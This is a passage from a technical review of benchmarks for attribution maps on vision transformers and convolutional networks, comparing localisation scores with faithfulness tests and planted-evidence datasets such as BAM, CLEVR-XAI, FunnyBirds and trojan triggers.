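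Other limits make it harder to link score differences to architecture. The benchmark used one random seed, and its backbones range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so size and design vary together. The backbones are also public checkpoints that weren't trained under a common recipe. Each map explains the backbone's own prediction, so when two backbones disagree about an image, they are scored on maps for different classes.

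On PVT-v2, MobileViT and EfficientViT-B1, all 33 box scores end in an even digit at two decimal places. Scores from 50 images would always do so, but about half the scores from 1,000 images should end in an odd digit. If some columns come from 50 images, their sampling error is several times larger than it would be with 1,000 images, and a perfect 1.00 is easier to get.

### The same architecture with different training

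Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, kept the architecture fixed and varied the starting weights. They trained ViT-B/16 on four two-class medical tasks, such as deciding whether an image shows a polyp. The starting weights were either random or came from ImageNet training with labels, with DINO, or with MAE, which learns to reconstruct hidden patches.

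Medical experts drew boxes on 50 images with the disease for each task. Chung and colleagues scored the maps with the pointing game and with IoU, for which they kept the top 5% of pixels, drew the smallest box around them and compared it with the experts' box. These are the results for two of the tasks, with the pointing game first and IoU second:

| Task | Starting weights | Accuracy (%) | Grad-CAM | Last-layer attention | Chefer-LRP |
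|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon polyps | Random | 96.0 | 0.64 / 0.36 | 0.96 / 0.45 | 0.54 / 0.33 |
| | Labels | 99.7 | 0.38 / 0.27 | 0.36 / 0.42 | 0.54 / 0.55 |
| | DINO | 99.6 | 0.76 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.54 | 0.86 / 0.63 |
| | MAE | 99.6 | 0.56 / 0.41 | 0.96 / 0.67 | 0.98 / 0.73 |
| Inflamed oesophagus | Random | 69.3 | 0.88 / 0.54 | 0.98 / 0.36 | 0.72 / 0.34 |
| | Labels | 85.3 | 0.80 / 0.44 | 0.88 / 0.59 | 0.92 / 0.61 |
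| | DINO | 85.0 | 0.72 / 0.32 | 0.96 / 0.43 | 0.90 / 0.48 |
| | MAE | 85.5 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.82 / 0.59 | 0.80 / 0.62 |

On the polyp task, the three pretrained networks are equally accurate, but the pointing-game score for attention ranges from 0.36 to 0.96 across them. Grad-CAM scores slightly higher than attention with DINO weights (0.76 vs. 0.68) but far lower with MAE weights (0.56 vs. 0.96). With 50 images, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.07. Grad-CAM's small lead with DINO weights could therefore be sampling noise, but the range for attention and the gap between the methods with MAE weights are far too large to be.

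The best kind of pretraining varied between datasets. On breast tumours, attention scored 0.52 in the pointing game with DINO weights and 0.30 with weights trained on labels. On bone X-rays, it scored slightly higher with the label-trained weights, at 0.94 compared with 0.90 for DINO.

The oesophagus results show that a high localisation score is not evidence of a good network. The network with random starting weights is the least accurate and recognises only 61% of diseased images. Yet the peak of its attention missed the box in only one of the 50 boxed images, even though it called about 20 of them healthy if they are typical of the diseased images. Chung and colleagues warn that the boxes for this task and for the X-rays are large, which inflates the scores, and they recommend masks instead.

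Chung and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is inadequate for ViTs, but it was the best method on ViT-B/16 in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues. The two studies used different images and training, and they also implemented Grad-CAM differently. Chung and colleagues applied it to the last self-attention layer, following Chefer and colleagues, while Nishankar and colleagues used the patch tokens that enter that layer.

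The tests of CAAP by Izadi and colleagues show similar shifts on natural images. These are pointing-game scores against ImageNet-S masks for four Large-size ViTs, in percent, with margins of up to 4.4 points:

| Method | ViT-L/16 | CLIP-L/14 | DINOv2-L/14 | DeiT III-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 14.8 | 32.8 | 33.6 | 3.1 |
| Chefer-LRP | 20.3 | 40.6 | 36.7 | 34.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 50.0 | 56.3 | 43.8 | 70.3 |
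| ViT-CX | 53.1 | 50.8 | 45.3 | 52.3 |
| CAAP | 73.4 | 74.2 | 41.4 | 82.8 |

CAAP leads clearly on three networks but is level with Grad-CAM and ViT-CX on DINOv2. If the masks cover about 18% of the image, as they did in the August benchmark, a random pixel would score about 18%, far above Rollout's 3.1% on DeiT III. Rollout's peak must therefore land on the background more often than chance. High-norm tokens, which Darcet and colleagues found in DeiT III, would explain this, but the experiment included no test of this explanation.

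### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Each score in these tables depends on both the attribution method and the trained network, and the two effects aren't additive. Grad-CAM scores higher than LIME on ViT-B/16 (0.93 to 0.87) but lower on EfficientViT-B2 (0.55 to 0.90), so a paper that tested only the first network would give the opposite advice from one that tested only the second.

Experimenters comparing attribution methods need to use exactly the same checkpoint for each, including its classification head. Gairola and colleagues raised Chefer-LRP's GridPG score by 16 points by changing only the loss used to train the head. The images, the class to explain, the target region and the processing of the maps also have to match. A claim about ViTs in general needs results from several backbones, reported separately because averaging can hide a reversal like the one between Grad-CAM and LIME.

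Comparing architectures is harder because the networks should have similar sizes and accuracy and share their training data and recipe. Each design also needs several training runs to show how much its score varies by chance. Using only images that all the networks classify correctly would ensure that every map of an image explains the same class. Some differences will remain, since Grad-CAM on a 7 x 7 grid isn't the same measurement as Grad-CAM on a 14 x 14 grid.

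An experimenter could use the method of Jiang and colleagues to move a single ViT's high-norm tokens into an added register, confirm that the predictions stay the same, and score every attribution method before and after the move. This would be an unusually clean test, because the architecture, the training and nearly all of the weights' behaviour would be identical in both runs. Any change in the ranking of the methods would therefore come from where the network stores information.

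## Whether the annotated object is the evidence the model used

A network can recognise a train by the tracks or a boat by the water. A correct attribution map would mark the tracks or the water, but a localisation benchmark would give it a low score. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) uses these examples to argue that explaining a model has a different goal from segmenting an image. The right ground truth would be the locations the model used, which people can't draw by hand.

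For convolutional networks that end in a single fully connected layer, HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, provably shows exactly which locations in the last feature map contributed to the class score. The proof doesn't cover which pixels shaped the features at each location. This limitation would matter more in a ViT, where attention mixes information between patch tokens.

High accuracy doesn't show that a network uses the object. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives the example of a car classifier, which could rely on the body of the car or on the highway behind it. Ordinary training does nothing to stop the network from using only the highway. If most cars in the test images are also on highways, a network that relies on the highway will still classify them correctly.

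### How a wrong map can win

Consider a network that gives a photograph a logit of 10 for "car". The road contributes 8 and the car itself 2, and blanking out either one removes its contribution. The table compares a correct map with one that simply outlines the car:

| | Correct map | Map that outlines the car |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution on the road | 80% | 15% |
| Attribution on the car | 20% | 85% |
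| Energy pointing game | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pointing game | miss | hit |
| Logit after blanking out the region with most attribution | 2 | 8 |

Both localisation scores favour the wrong map, although blanking out the road does far more damage to the prediction.

A small share of such photographs can reverse a ranking. Say that a correct method has an energy score of 0.90 when the network relies on the object and 0.20 when it relies on context, while a method that always outlines the object scores 0.85. If the network relies on context in a share q of the images, the correct method averages

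0.90(1 − q) + 0.20q = 0.90 − 0.70q

This falls below 0.85 once q exceeds about 7%.

The same problem arises when the network uses both the object and its surroundings. If 70% of the evidence is on the object, a correct map has an energy score of 0.70, and a map that scores 0.90 overstates the object's share. The ideal score is therefore the object's true share of the evidence, which experimenters rarely know unless they put the evidence in the image themselves.

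*READ* (2026), a paper on attribution for video models, notes that a fixed centre map gets substantial localisation scores and gives this as a reason to test faithfulness as well.

### A detector trained to use a marker

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) raise the same objection in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*. They trained an object detector, YOLOv3, that could rely on something besides the object. Before training, they put a coloured dot on a top corner of the object's bounding box in every COCO training image with a fire hydrant or a stop sign.

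On ordinary test images without dots, the detector's average precision fell by a relative 11% for hydrants and 13% for stop signs. It didn't fall for the other classes, so the detector had apparently come to rely partly on the dot. When Petsiuk and colleagues moved the dot onto plain background, the detector could mistake the background for a hydrant, and their D-RISE map correctly highlighted the dot.

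A map that marks the dot in one of the training images would fail the pointing game against the hydrant's mask. It might pass against the bounding box, because a dot centred on the box's corner lies partly inside it. The same correct explanation could therefore count as a hit or a miss depending on whether the benchmark uses boxes or masks.

Petsiuk and colleagues also report context cues that nobody planted. D-RISE's maps, averaged over many sink detections, highlighted the area above the box, where the tap usually is. COCO's annotators hadn't labelled the tap as part of the sink, but the detector seemed to use it. This evidence depends on D-RISE's maps being right, so it is weaker than the evidence from the dots experiment, where the loss of precision was independent of the maps.

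Neither result shows how often an image classifier relies on context. A detector also has to predict the edges of the object, which gives it another reason to use a dot on the corner. When the dot was inside the hydrant's box, for example, the detector drew a narrower box.

Petsiuk and colleagues still report the pointing game, but they add removal tests. D-RISE scores 84.6% against masks, and the plain gradient scores 52.0%. But the two methods score almost the same, 0.044 and 0.046 (lower is better), when they remove the highest-ranked pixels first.

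### The case for using annotations anyway

People draw the boxes and masks without knowing the network or the attribution method, so neither can influence the ground truth. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta treat features inside the box as more relevant to the label than those outside it. They prefer box scores to faithfulness measures because they want to know whether the network associates relevant features with the label. They concede that many boxes are too big or miss some of the relevant objects.

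But whether a network uses relevant features depends on the network, and their own results show that the network strongly affects the score. The plain gradient places 47% of its energy inside the boxes on a standard ResNet-50 and 60% on a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks. The second network may rely more on the object, or its gradients may be less noisy. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta offer a geometric explanation, in which robust training makes the gradient follow nearby decision boundaries more closely.

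A more modest defence of using annotations is that, in most photographs, the annotated object is more likely to have influenced the class score than a random piece of background. A method that scores near chance over thousands of images is therefore probably poor, unless the network ignores the objects. This reasoning is much less helpful for choosing between two good methods whose scores differ by a few points, because the network's use of context could account for the whole difference.

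Removal tests, the main alternative, have problems of their own. It isn't even obvious what removing part of an image should mean. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish several definitions, including these two, where S is the set of pixels that stay:

f(x_S, x′_rest)

E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

One definition of removing an object fills the gap from a fixed reference image x′, such as a plain grey one. A second averages the model's output over all plausible ways to fill the gap, given the remaining pixels. Most removal tests use something like the first definition because it is easy to compute. But it produces pictures such as a road with a grey hole in it, and the network may respond to the hole as well as to the missing car. Under the second definition, the road makes it likely that the gap is filled with another car, so the score for "car" might hardly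 fall.

Sarpong and Commey also note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have led to incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. *Playing the Network Backward* cites the unfamiliar images that removal tests produce as one reason to choose a method's settings by localisation, which has an external ground truth.

### Tuning a method on localisation

*Playing the Network Backward* measured the downside of this choice on ViT-B/16. The study covered 2,021 configurations of various attribution methods on three networks, including 791 on ViT-B/16. For each method with adjustable settings, the researchers ranked the configurations on the 50 tuning images by energy in the mask, the pointing game and top-k intersection, and selected the one with the best sum of ranks. They selected a second configuration the same way using three removal scores, then tested both on the 565 test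 images.

Pixel flipping is one of the removal scores. The experimenters replace pixels with the image's mean colour, starting with those with the most attribution, and record the logit of the annotated class after each step. The score in the table below is roughly the average logit while the first fifth of the pixels is replaced, so lower is better. Selectivity is similar but removes squares of 39 x 39 pixels. The last column measures robustness as the largest relative change in the attribution map when the experimenters add random noise to the image 50 times, and lower is better there too.

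| Method | Settings chosen for | Energy in the mask | Pixel flipping | Selectivity | Change under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing Game | localisation | 0.711 | 7.48 | 5.11 | 0.729 |
| Routing Game | faithfulness | 0.549 | 6.78 | 4.81 | 0.257 |
| Routing Game | basic version, not tuned | 0.509 | 6.97 | 4.85 | 0.166 |
| AttnLRP | localisation | 0.644 | 6.43 | 4.58 | 0.456 |
| AttnLRP | faithfulness | 0.629 | 6.12 | 4.44 | 0.416 |
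| LRP-γ | localisation | 0.644 | 6.64 | 4.45 | 0.300 |
| LRP-γ | faithfulness | 0.614 | 6.40 | 4.60 | 0.394 |

The Routing Game tuned for localisation has the highest energy score but does about one logit worse than AttnLRP on pixel flipping. The 95% intervals don't overlap on either score. Tuning also made the Routing Game's maps change more than four times as much under noise as those of the basic version.

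The pixel-flipping result doesn't seem to depend on removing individual pixels, because selectivity removes whole squares and also favours AttnLRP. The robustness result is harder to interpret, since a map ought to change if noise alters what the network relies on. Attention rollout changes by only 0.208, yet its pixel-flipping score of 8.06 is about as poor as the plain gradient's.

Tuning for localisation reduces faithfulness more for some methods than for others. Choosing AttnLRP's settings for faithfulness instead lowers its energy score by only 0.015 and improves pixel flipping by 0.31. For the Routing Game, the same switch lowers energy by 0.162 and improves pixel flipping by 0.70.

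Localisation and faithfulness agree fairly well across methods. Ranking the 12 existing methods on ViT-B/16 by energy and by pixel flipping gives a rank correlation of about 0.79. Gradient, rollout and Integrated Gradients take the last three places on both lists, while AttnLRP and LRP-γ take the first two. This supports the modest defence of annotations, because scoring against the masks does identify the poor methods. But the tuned Routing Game would rank first among 13 by energy and only sixth by pixel flipping, so the two scores can disagree once someone tunes a method for localisation.

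### The effect of temperature

The Routing Game's most important setting is its temperature, τ. When the method passes attribution back through a layer, each input gets a share in proportion to its contribution raised to the power 1/τ. At τ = 1, this is simply its share of the total. At τ = 0.4, an input that supplied 60% of the positive total gets

0.6^2.5 / (0.6^2.5 + 0.4^2.5) = 73%

and the one that supplied the other 40% gets 27%. A low temperature therefore exaggerates the larger contributions. If these usually come from the object, it moves attribution from the background onto the object, even where the background also contributed.

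The experimenters varied the temperature on the test images, keeping the other settings at the values chosen for localisation:

| Temperature | Energy in the mask | Pixel flipping | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.723 | 7.64 | 5.20 |
| 0.4 (chosen) | 0.711 | 7.48 | 5.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 7.31 | 4.97 |
| 0.6 | 0.632 | 7.00 | 4.85 |
| 0.7 | 0.556 | 6.97 | 4.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.506 | 7.13 | 5.01 |
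| 0.9 | 0.477 | 7.28 | 5.14 |
| 1.0 | 0.461 | 7.42 | 5.25 |

The energy score falls steadily from 0.723 to 0.461 as the temperature rises, but both removal scores are best near the middle, at 0.6 or 0.7. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 improves all three scores, perhaps because it suppresses small, noisy contributions. Lowering it below 0.6 raises the energy score further but worsens both removal scores.

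Temperatures of 0.4 and 1.0 give almost equal pixel-flipping scores, 7.48 and 7.42, although their energy scores differ by 0.25. This is probably because the broad map at 1.0 gives too much attribution to regions that hardly affected the prediction, while the sharp map at 0.4 gives too little to regions that did affect it. *Playing the Network Backward* says that maps at higher temperatures also show surroundings that the network used. The removal scores support this only up to a temperature of 0.7, above which they get worse again.

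### What a separate test set can't catch

The Routing Game's lead depends entirely on tuning, since its basic version has a lower energy score than eight of the existing methods. Of the 791 configurations on ViT-B/16, 688 belong to the Routing Game and its averaged version, and only one to Chefer-LRP. A search over many configurations can find one that does well by luck, but luck is an unlikely explanation here because the score changes smoothly with temperature and the test images were not used to choose the configuration.

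The experimenters also tested the Routing Game on PASCAL VOC 2012 without retuning its settings. They did retune the existing methods, on 556 separate image-class pairs, which gave those methods an advantage. The Routing Game still led on energy, but it was still weak on pixel flipping, where AttnLRP did better (2.31 to 3.06), and in the pointing game, where Chefer-LRP did better (72.9% to 56.2%).

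So the settings made the method put more of its energy on objects in general, not just in a few ImageNet photographs. Testing on separate images, or even a separate dataset, can reveal settings that suit only the validation images. It can't reveal a bias in the score itself, because a score that gives too much credit for energy on the object does so on every dataset.

A high score is weaker evidence that a method explains the network well if researchers tuned the method on that score. This applies to removal scores too, since a search over settings could exploit the network's odd responses to blanked-out pixels. It is safer to choose settings with one kind of test and judge the method with another. *Playing the Network Backward* reports results for every tunable method with settings chosen for localisation and with settings chosen for removal scores, so readers can see the trade-off. If it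 had reported only the energy score, with settings chosen for localisation, the Routing Game would have looked like the best method.

Methods with different numbers of settings also need comparable searches over those settings. To keep the comparison fair, evaluators might try the same number of configurations for each method, or report each method's untuned score alongside its tuned one.

### Better localisation on brain scans

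Medical researchers often have to decide whether the network or the explanation is to blame for poor localisation. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) asks whether a low score can count against an explanation method if the networks are inconsistent. It cites one medical imaging study that concluded from low scores that explanations are unreliable, and another that traced inconsistent explanations to the networks.

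In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to classify brain tumours into three types. Their dataset has 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, with tumour masks by experienced radiologists. They trained one version of the network in the ordinary way and another with Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), and explained both with Grad-CAM.

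CGC adds a term to the training loss. If the experimenter crops or flips a scan, the Grad-CAM map should change in the same way, and it should differ from the maps of other scans. The training doesn't use the tumour masks. These are the averages over five splits of the patients:

| Score | Ordinary training | CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% |
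| Relevance mass accuracy | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localisation scores rose overall and for each tumour type. Of the three faithfulness tests, insertion improved, deletion got worse, and removing whole regions made no difference. The results also conflict within single tumour types. For meningiomas, deletion improved from 0.69 to 0.41, but insertion worsened from 0.96 to 0.90.

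Akter and colleagues conclude that better localisation isn't evidence of better faithfulness in general. But their results don't show that faithfulness stayed the same. The overall insertion and deletion scores each changed by 0.05, while their standard deviations across the five splits were 0.06 to 0.07, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement or decline.

The experiment also changed the network, whereas most comparisons in attribution research change only the method. If CGC made the network rely more on the tumour, and Grad-CAM explained both networks equally well, localisation would rise while faithfulness stayed the same, and both measurements would be right. Alternatively, CGC may have moved the maps onto the tumour without changing what the network uses. Using the radiologists' masks to blank out the tumour in the images given to both networks would help to separate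 these cases. A larger fall in the class score with CGC would probably mean that the network had come to rely more on the tumour.

Pituitary tumours are a possible real example of the objection from context. With ordinary training, the network classifies them with 94.9% accuracy, but Grad-CAM's peak falls on the tumour in only 7.1% of cases. Akter and colleagues point out that, in earlier research, a network could predict the tumour type in this dataset without seeing the tumour, for instance from the anatomy and the choice of slice. The low localisation score therefore can't distinguish between Grad-CAM correctly pointing to other evidence and Grad-CAM failing to find the tumour that the network used.

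This case shows that localisation can improve substantially without a consistent gain in faithfulness, and the reasoning isn't specific to convolutional networks. It can't show how often this happens in ViTs or how large the gap would be, because Akter and colleagues used one convolutional network, one attribution method, one random seed and a dataset with a known bias. Grad-CAM also works differently on a ViT that classifies from a class token, and mixing between patch tokens is another reason its maps can miss the evidence.

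The ViT-B/16 results in *Playing the Network Backward* are more direct evidence about ViTs, although they come from a single trained network. A ViT version of the brain scan experiment could use several attribution methods and training runs. It could also remove the tumour more cleanly by leaving its patch tokens out of the sequence instead of painting over the pixels. Experimenters would still need to check that the network still works with tokens missing, for example by leaving out the same number at random.

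## Tests in which the evidence is planted

Experimenters can plant the evidence themselves so that they don't have to guess what a network used. DiFull controls the evidence by disconnecting parts of the network. Most other tests control it through the images or their labels, then check that the network depends on the planted evidence.

### Objects pasted onto scenes

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduces BAM, a dataset made by cutting objects out of COCO photographs and pasting them at random positions onto photographs of scenes. BAM has 1,000 images for each combination of ten objects, such as dogs and backpacks, and ten scenes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests.

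They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same pictures. To check what each network relied on, they removed either the scene or the object and measured accuracy:

| Test images | Object network (%) | Scene network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Object on its scene | 91.1 | 94.0 |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1 | 9.8 |
| Scene without the object | 9.7 | 95.5 |

Chance is 10%, so each network depends on its own part of the picture and does slightly better without the other part.

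The main score is the object network's average attribution on the object minus the scene network's. A method that outlines the object in the same way whatever the network has learned scores zero. Grad-CAM did best among the methods that produce maps. The plain gradient showed little contrast between the networks, but it and Grad-CAM did best on a second test, which checks whether the scene network's map gives the object less attribution than the background that the object covers. Guided Backpropagation drew the edges of a dog regardless of how much the dog mattered.

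Yang and Kim also varied how much a scene network relied on a dog. When only the bamboo forests contained dogs in training, removing the dog cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. With dogs in six of the ten scene classes, the drop was still 14 points, but with seven or more it was at most two. Grad-CAM's attribution to the dog followed these drops closely. Yang and Kim tested no ViTs. They say that a method that fails an easy test like BAM will probably fail harder ones, but they don't claim that a method that does well on BAM will be right about real photographs.

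### Questions about rendered scenes

In CLEVR-XAI, a network answers questions about computer-rendered pictures of three to ten geometric objects on a grey surface. For the question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the ground truth is the sphere's exact mask. A question about a different object in the same picture has a different mask, so a map that always marks the same object can't score well. The dataset has 39,761 simple questions like the one about the sphere and 100,000 complex ones that can involve several objects.

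The only network tested was a Relation Network, which combines convolutional layers with a module that reads the question. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. These are the average shares of attribution on the target object and on all objects together, for simple questions with correct answers:

| Method | Target object | All objects |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 |
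| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 |

Integrated Gradients places almost all of its attribution on objects, but about a quarter of the total falls on the wrong ones. Either the method is at fault or the network used those objects in its prediction.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* checks whether the network looks at the target object without removing any objects. It repeats the scoring on questions about colour, whose answers can be found only on the target. The scores of the best methods barely changed, which the paper takes as confirmation that the network looks at the target. But this check relies on the attribution maps, whose accuracy the benchmark is supposed to measure. The paper also acknowledges that the masks leave out shadows, which could help the network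 recognise a shape.

The scores are also inflated because the experimenters chose each method's settings on the benchmark itself. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with a baseline image in the dataset's average colour, but only 0.27 with a black one.

Planting the evidence doesn't by itself produce a stable ranking of methods. Grad-CAM did best on BAM but comes last on CLEVR-XAI, and Guided Backpropagation does much better on CLEVR-XAI than it did on BAM. Object size probably explains part of the difference. On targets of more than 1,000 pixels, about 6% of the picture, Grad-CAM's relevance rank accuracy rises from 0.17 to 0.55. The scores also measure different things, since BAM compares two networks and CLEVR-XAI compares one map with a mask.

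### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) goes further by removing the evidence piece by piece. It is the only one of the four main benchmarks here that tests a ViT. Its cartoon-like birds have five parts (beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail), each with 3 to 9 versions, which gives 2,592 possible birds. Hesse and colleagues picked 50 of these at random as species and rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects.

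Because the birds are computer models, the experimenters can render the same picture without the beak instead of painting a grey square over it. They also removed random parts from the birds in half of the training images, so a bird without a beak resembles images the network was trained on. For these training images, every species that matches the remaining parts counts as correct.

To score a map, they add up the attribution on each part and call a part important if its share exceeds a threshold. There are six scores, all from 0 to 1:

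- **Sufficient parts.** Some combinations of parts are enough to identify the species. The score is the share of such a combination that the map marks, using whichever combination fits the map best.
- **Preservation.** How often the prediction stays the same when only the important parts remain.
- **Deletion.** How often the prediction changes when the important parts are gone.
- **Distractibility.** The share of unimportant parts and background objects that the map correctly leaves unmarked. Something is unimportant if removing it lowers the logit by less than 5%.
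- **Single deletion.** The rank correlation between each part's attribution and the fall in the logit when that part is removed, rescaled so that 0.5 means no correlation.
- **Target sensitivity.** The experimenters compute maps for two other species, each of which shares a different pair of parts with the bird. The score is how often a pair gets more attribution in the map for its own species.

The ViT-B/16 classified 98% of the birds correctly and didn't depend on any single background object. These are its results:

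| Method | Sufficient parts | Preservation | Deletion | Distractibility | Single deletion | Target sensitivity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer-LRP | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| RISE | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
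| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Input x Gradient | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Attention rollout | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.52 |
| LIME | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

The overall score averages single deletion, target sensitivity, and a completeness score built from the first four columns. It is misleading for the last two methods. LIME's maps here only mark pixels as important or not, so Hesse and colleagues couldn't use them to rank parts and entered zeros. Rollout has a zero because its map is the same for every species.

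Chefer-LRP scores well on nearly every measure. Grad-CAM's target sensitivity of 0.48 is about what random maps would get, although it reached 0.93 on the convolutional network VGG16 and 0.78 on ResNet-50. On this ViT, Grad-CAM gave hardly any information about which parts supported which species. Hesse and colleagues used Chefer and colleagues' version of Grad-CAM for ViTs, so the result may not apply to other versions.

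Taking absolute values of Integrated Gradients improved the first three scores but cut target sensitivity from 0.91 to 0.74. Negative values apparently help show which parts belong to a different species. This is direct evidence from a ViT that removing the signs discards useful information.

Results are weak on single deletion, where even the best score, 0.79 for RISE, corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.58, and the correlation for Input x Gradient is 0.02. Rollout also beats Chefer-LRP on this test, even though it doesn't respond to the class at all. One possible reason is that adding up the attribution within each part favours large parts. A uniform map would rank the parts by size, and it would score well if removing a large tail usually mattered more than removing a small eye. Scoring a uniform map would show how much of the correlation comes from size.

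Small differences in the table may disappear when the model is retrained. When Hesse and colleagues compared two training runs of the ViT, the overall score for Integrated Gradients differed by 0.035, almost as much as Chefer-LRP's overall lead of 0.04 over it. The preservation score for Integrated Gradients differed by 0.11.

### Triggers that change the prediction

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden rule trained into a network that makes it give a wrong answer when a particular trigger appears. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, used four small pictures as triggers for their attribution tests. A smiley-face emoji, for example, makes the network label any photograph "bullfrog". They pasted 64 x 64-pixel triggers into one in every 3,000 training images, changed the labels of those images and continued training a ResNet-50 for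 two epochs. Each trigger then fooled the network on at least 85% of the relevant images, while the network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than two percentage points.

They then ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images with triggers and compared the maps with the trigger's mask. Their original score was the absolute difference between map and mask, averaged over pixels. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but nearly all lost to a blank map, which only occlusion frequently beat.

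The blank map does so well because the trigger covers just 8.2% of the image, so a map of zeros is wrong on only 8.2% of the pixels. Suppose a method gives every trigger pixel 0.5 and every other pixel 0.05. Its distance from the mask is

0.082 × 0.5 + 0.918 × 0.05 = 0.087

This is worse than the blank map's 0.082, even though the trigger stands out ten times as strongly as its surroundings.

In a later version, Casper and colleagues replaced the distance with the Pearson correlation between map and mask and added a VGG-19. The map in the example would get a perfect 1 under this score, because correlation ignores a constant background and scale. Occlusion was still the only method that consistently beat the edge detector, though five others, including LIME and the plain gradient, were modestly better than the detector on average. The distance score was therefore not the only reason for the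 poor results. However, the tests covered only convolutional networks.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, take an image containing a trigger and replace the pixels that a map ranks highest with the pixels at the same positions in the clean image. If the map is right, the replacement should undo the trigger's effect, so the test does not rely only on the trigger's outline. The replacement pixels come from a real picture, which avoids most of the unnatural appearance of grey or blurred patches.

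### Watermarks and a missing control

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found that an attribution map can mark planted evidence for the wrong reason. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on 9,600 photographs, some of which had a translucent watermark near the top. In one version of the dataset, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In another, half of each did, so the watermark could not help tell them apart. A third version had no watermarks.

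The table shows how well each network separated cats from dogs, as the percentage of cat-dog pairs that it ranked correctly:

| Watermarks in training | Tested with mostly dogs marked | Tested with half of each marked | Tested with none marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| On half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

Networks trained with the watermark mostly on dog images lost 13 points when it stopped being informative, so they had learned to use it. Networks trained with the watermark on half of the images of each animal hardly changed.

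Clark and colleagues then applied five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two forms of LRP, to each test photograph with and without the watermark. They divided the average attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. The presence of a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector and highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without watermarks.

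Without the two control groups, the same maps would have looked successful, because they marked the shortcut in the networks that used it. BAM protects against this mistake by comparing two networks. A trigger test on a single network lacks that protection, although an edge detector gives some idea of how conspicuous the trigger is.

The result has limits, though. The watermark lowered the performance of networks trained without it from 89.8% to 87.1%, so it did affect their outputs, and maps that marked it weren't entirely wrong. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values, which can hide a map's response to the trained weights. They left out Grad-CAM and occlusion, which did best on BAM and the trojan test.

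The experiment would be worth repeating on ViTs, and earlier work has already done parts of it. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, planted triggers in ViTs and found a direction in the activations that represents the trigger. Changing the activations along this direction reliably strengthened or weakened the trigger's effect, which is good evidence that the network relies on the direction. They did not study attribution maps, but an experimenter could score maps on the same networks. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) scores maps against a planted patch, and the share of attribution on the patch rises as more training images of dogs contain it. But that experiment used a small convolutional network, and its maps mark pixels in training images that influenced a prediction.

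A ViT test would also have to align the trigger with the patches. A 64 x 64 trigger can fill exactly 16 patches of ViT-B/16, but a trigger at a random position can touch 25. A patch-level map that marks all 25 equally would have only 64% of its energy on the trigger, although it couldn't have been more precise.

### What planting leaves unknown

Planting evidence in a region shows that the region matters, but not that every pixel in it does. If a network recognises the smiley face by its mouth alone, and the mouth takes up a tenth of the trigger, a map that marks only the mouth has a correlation of just 0.30 with the full mask.

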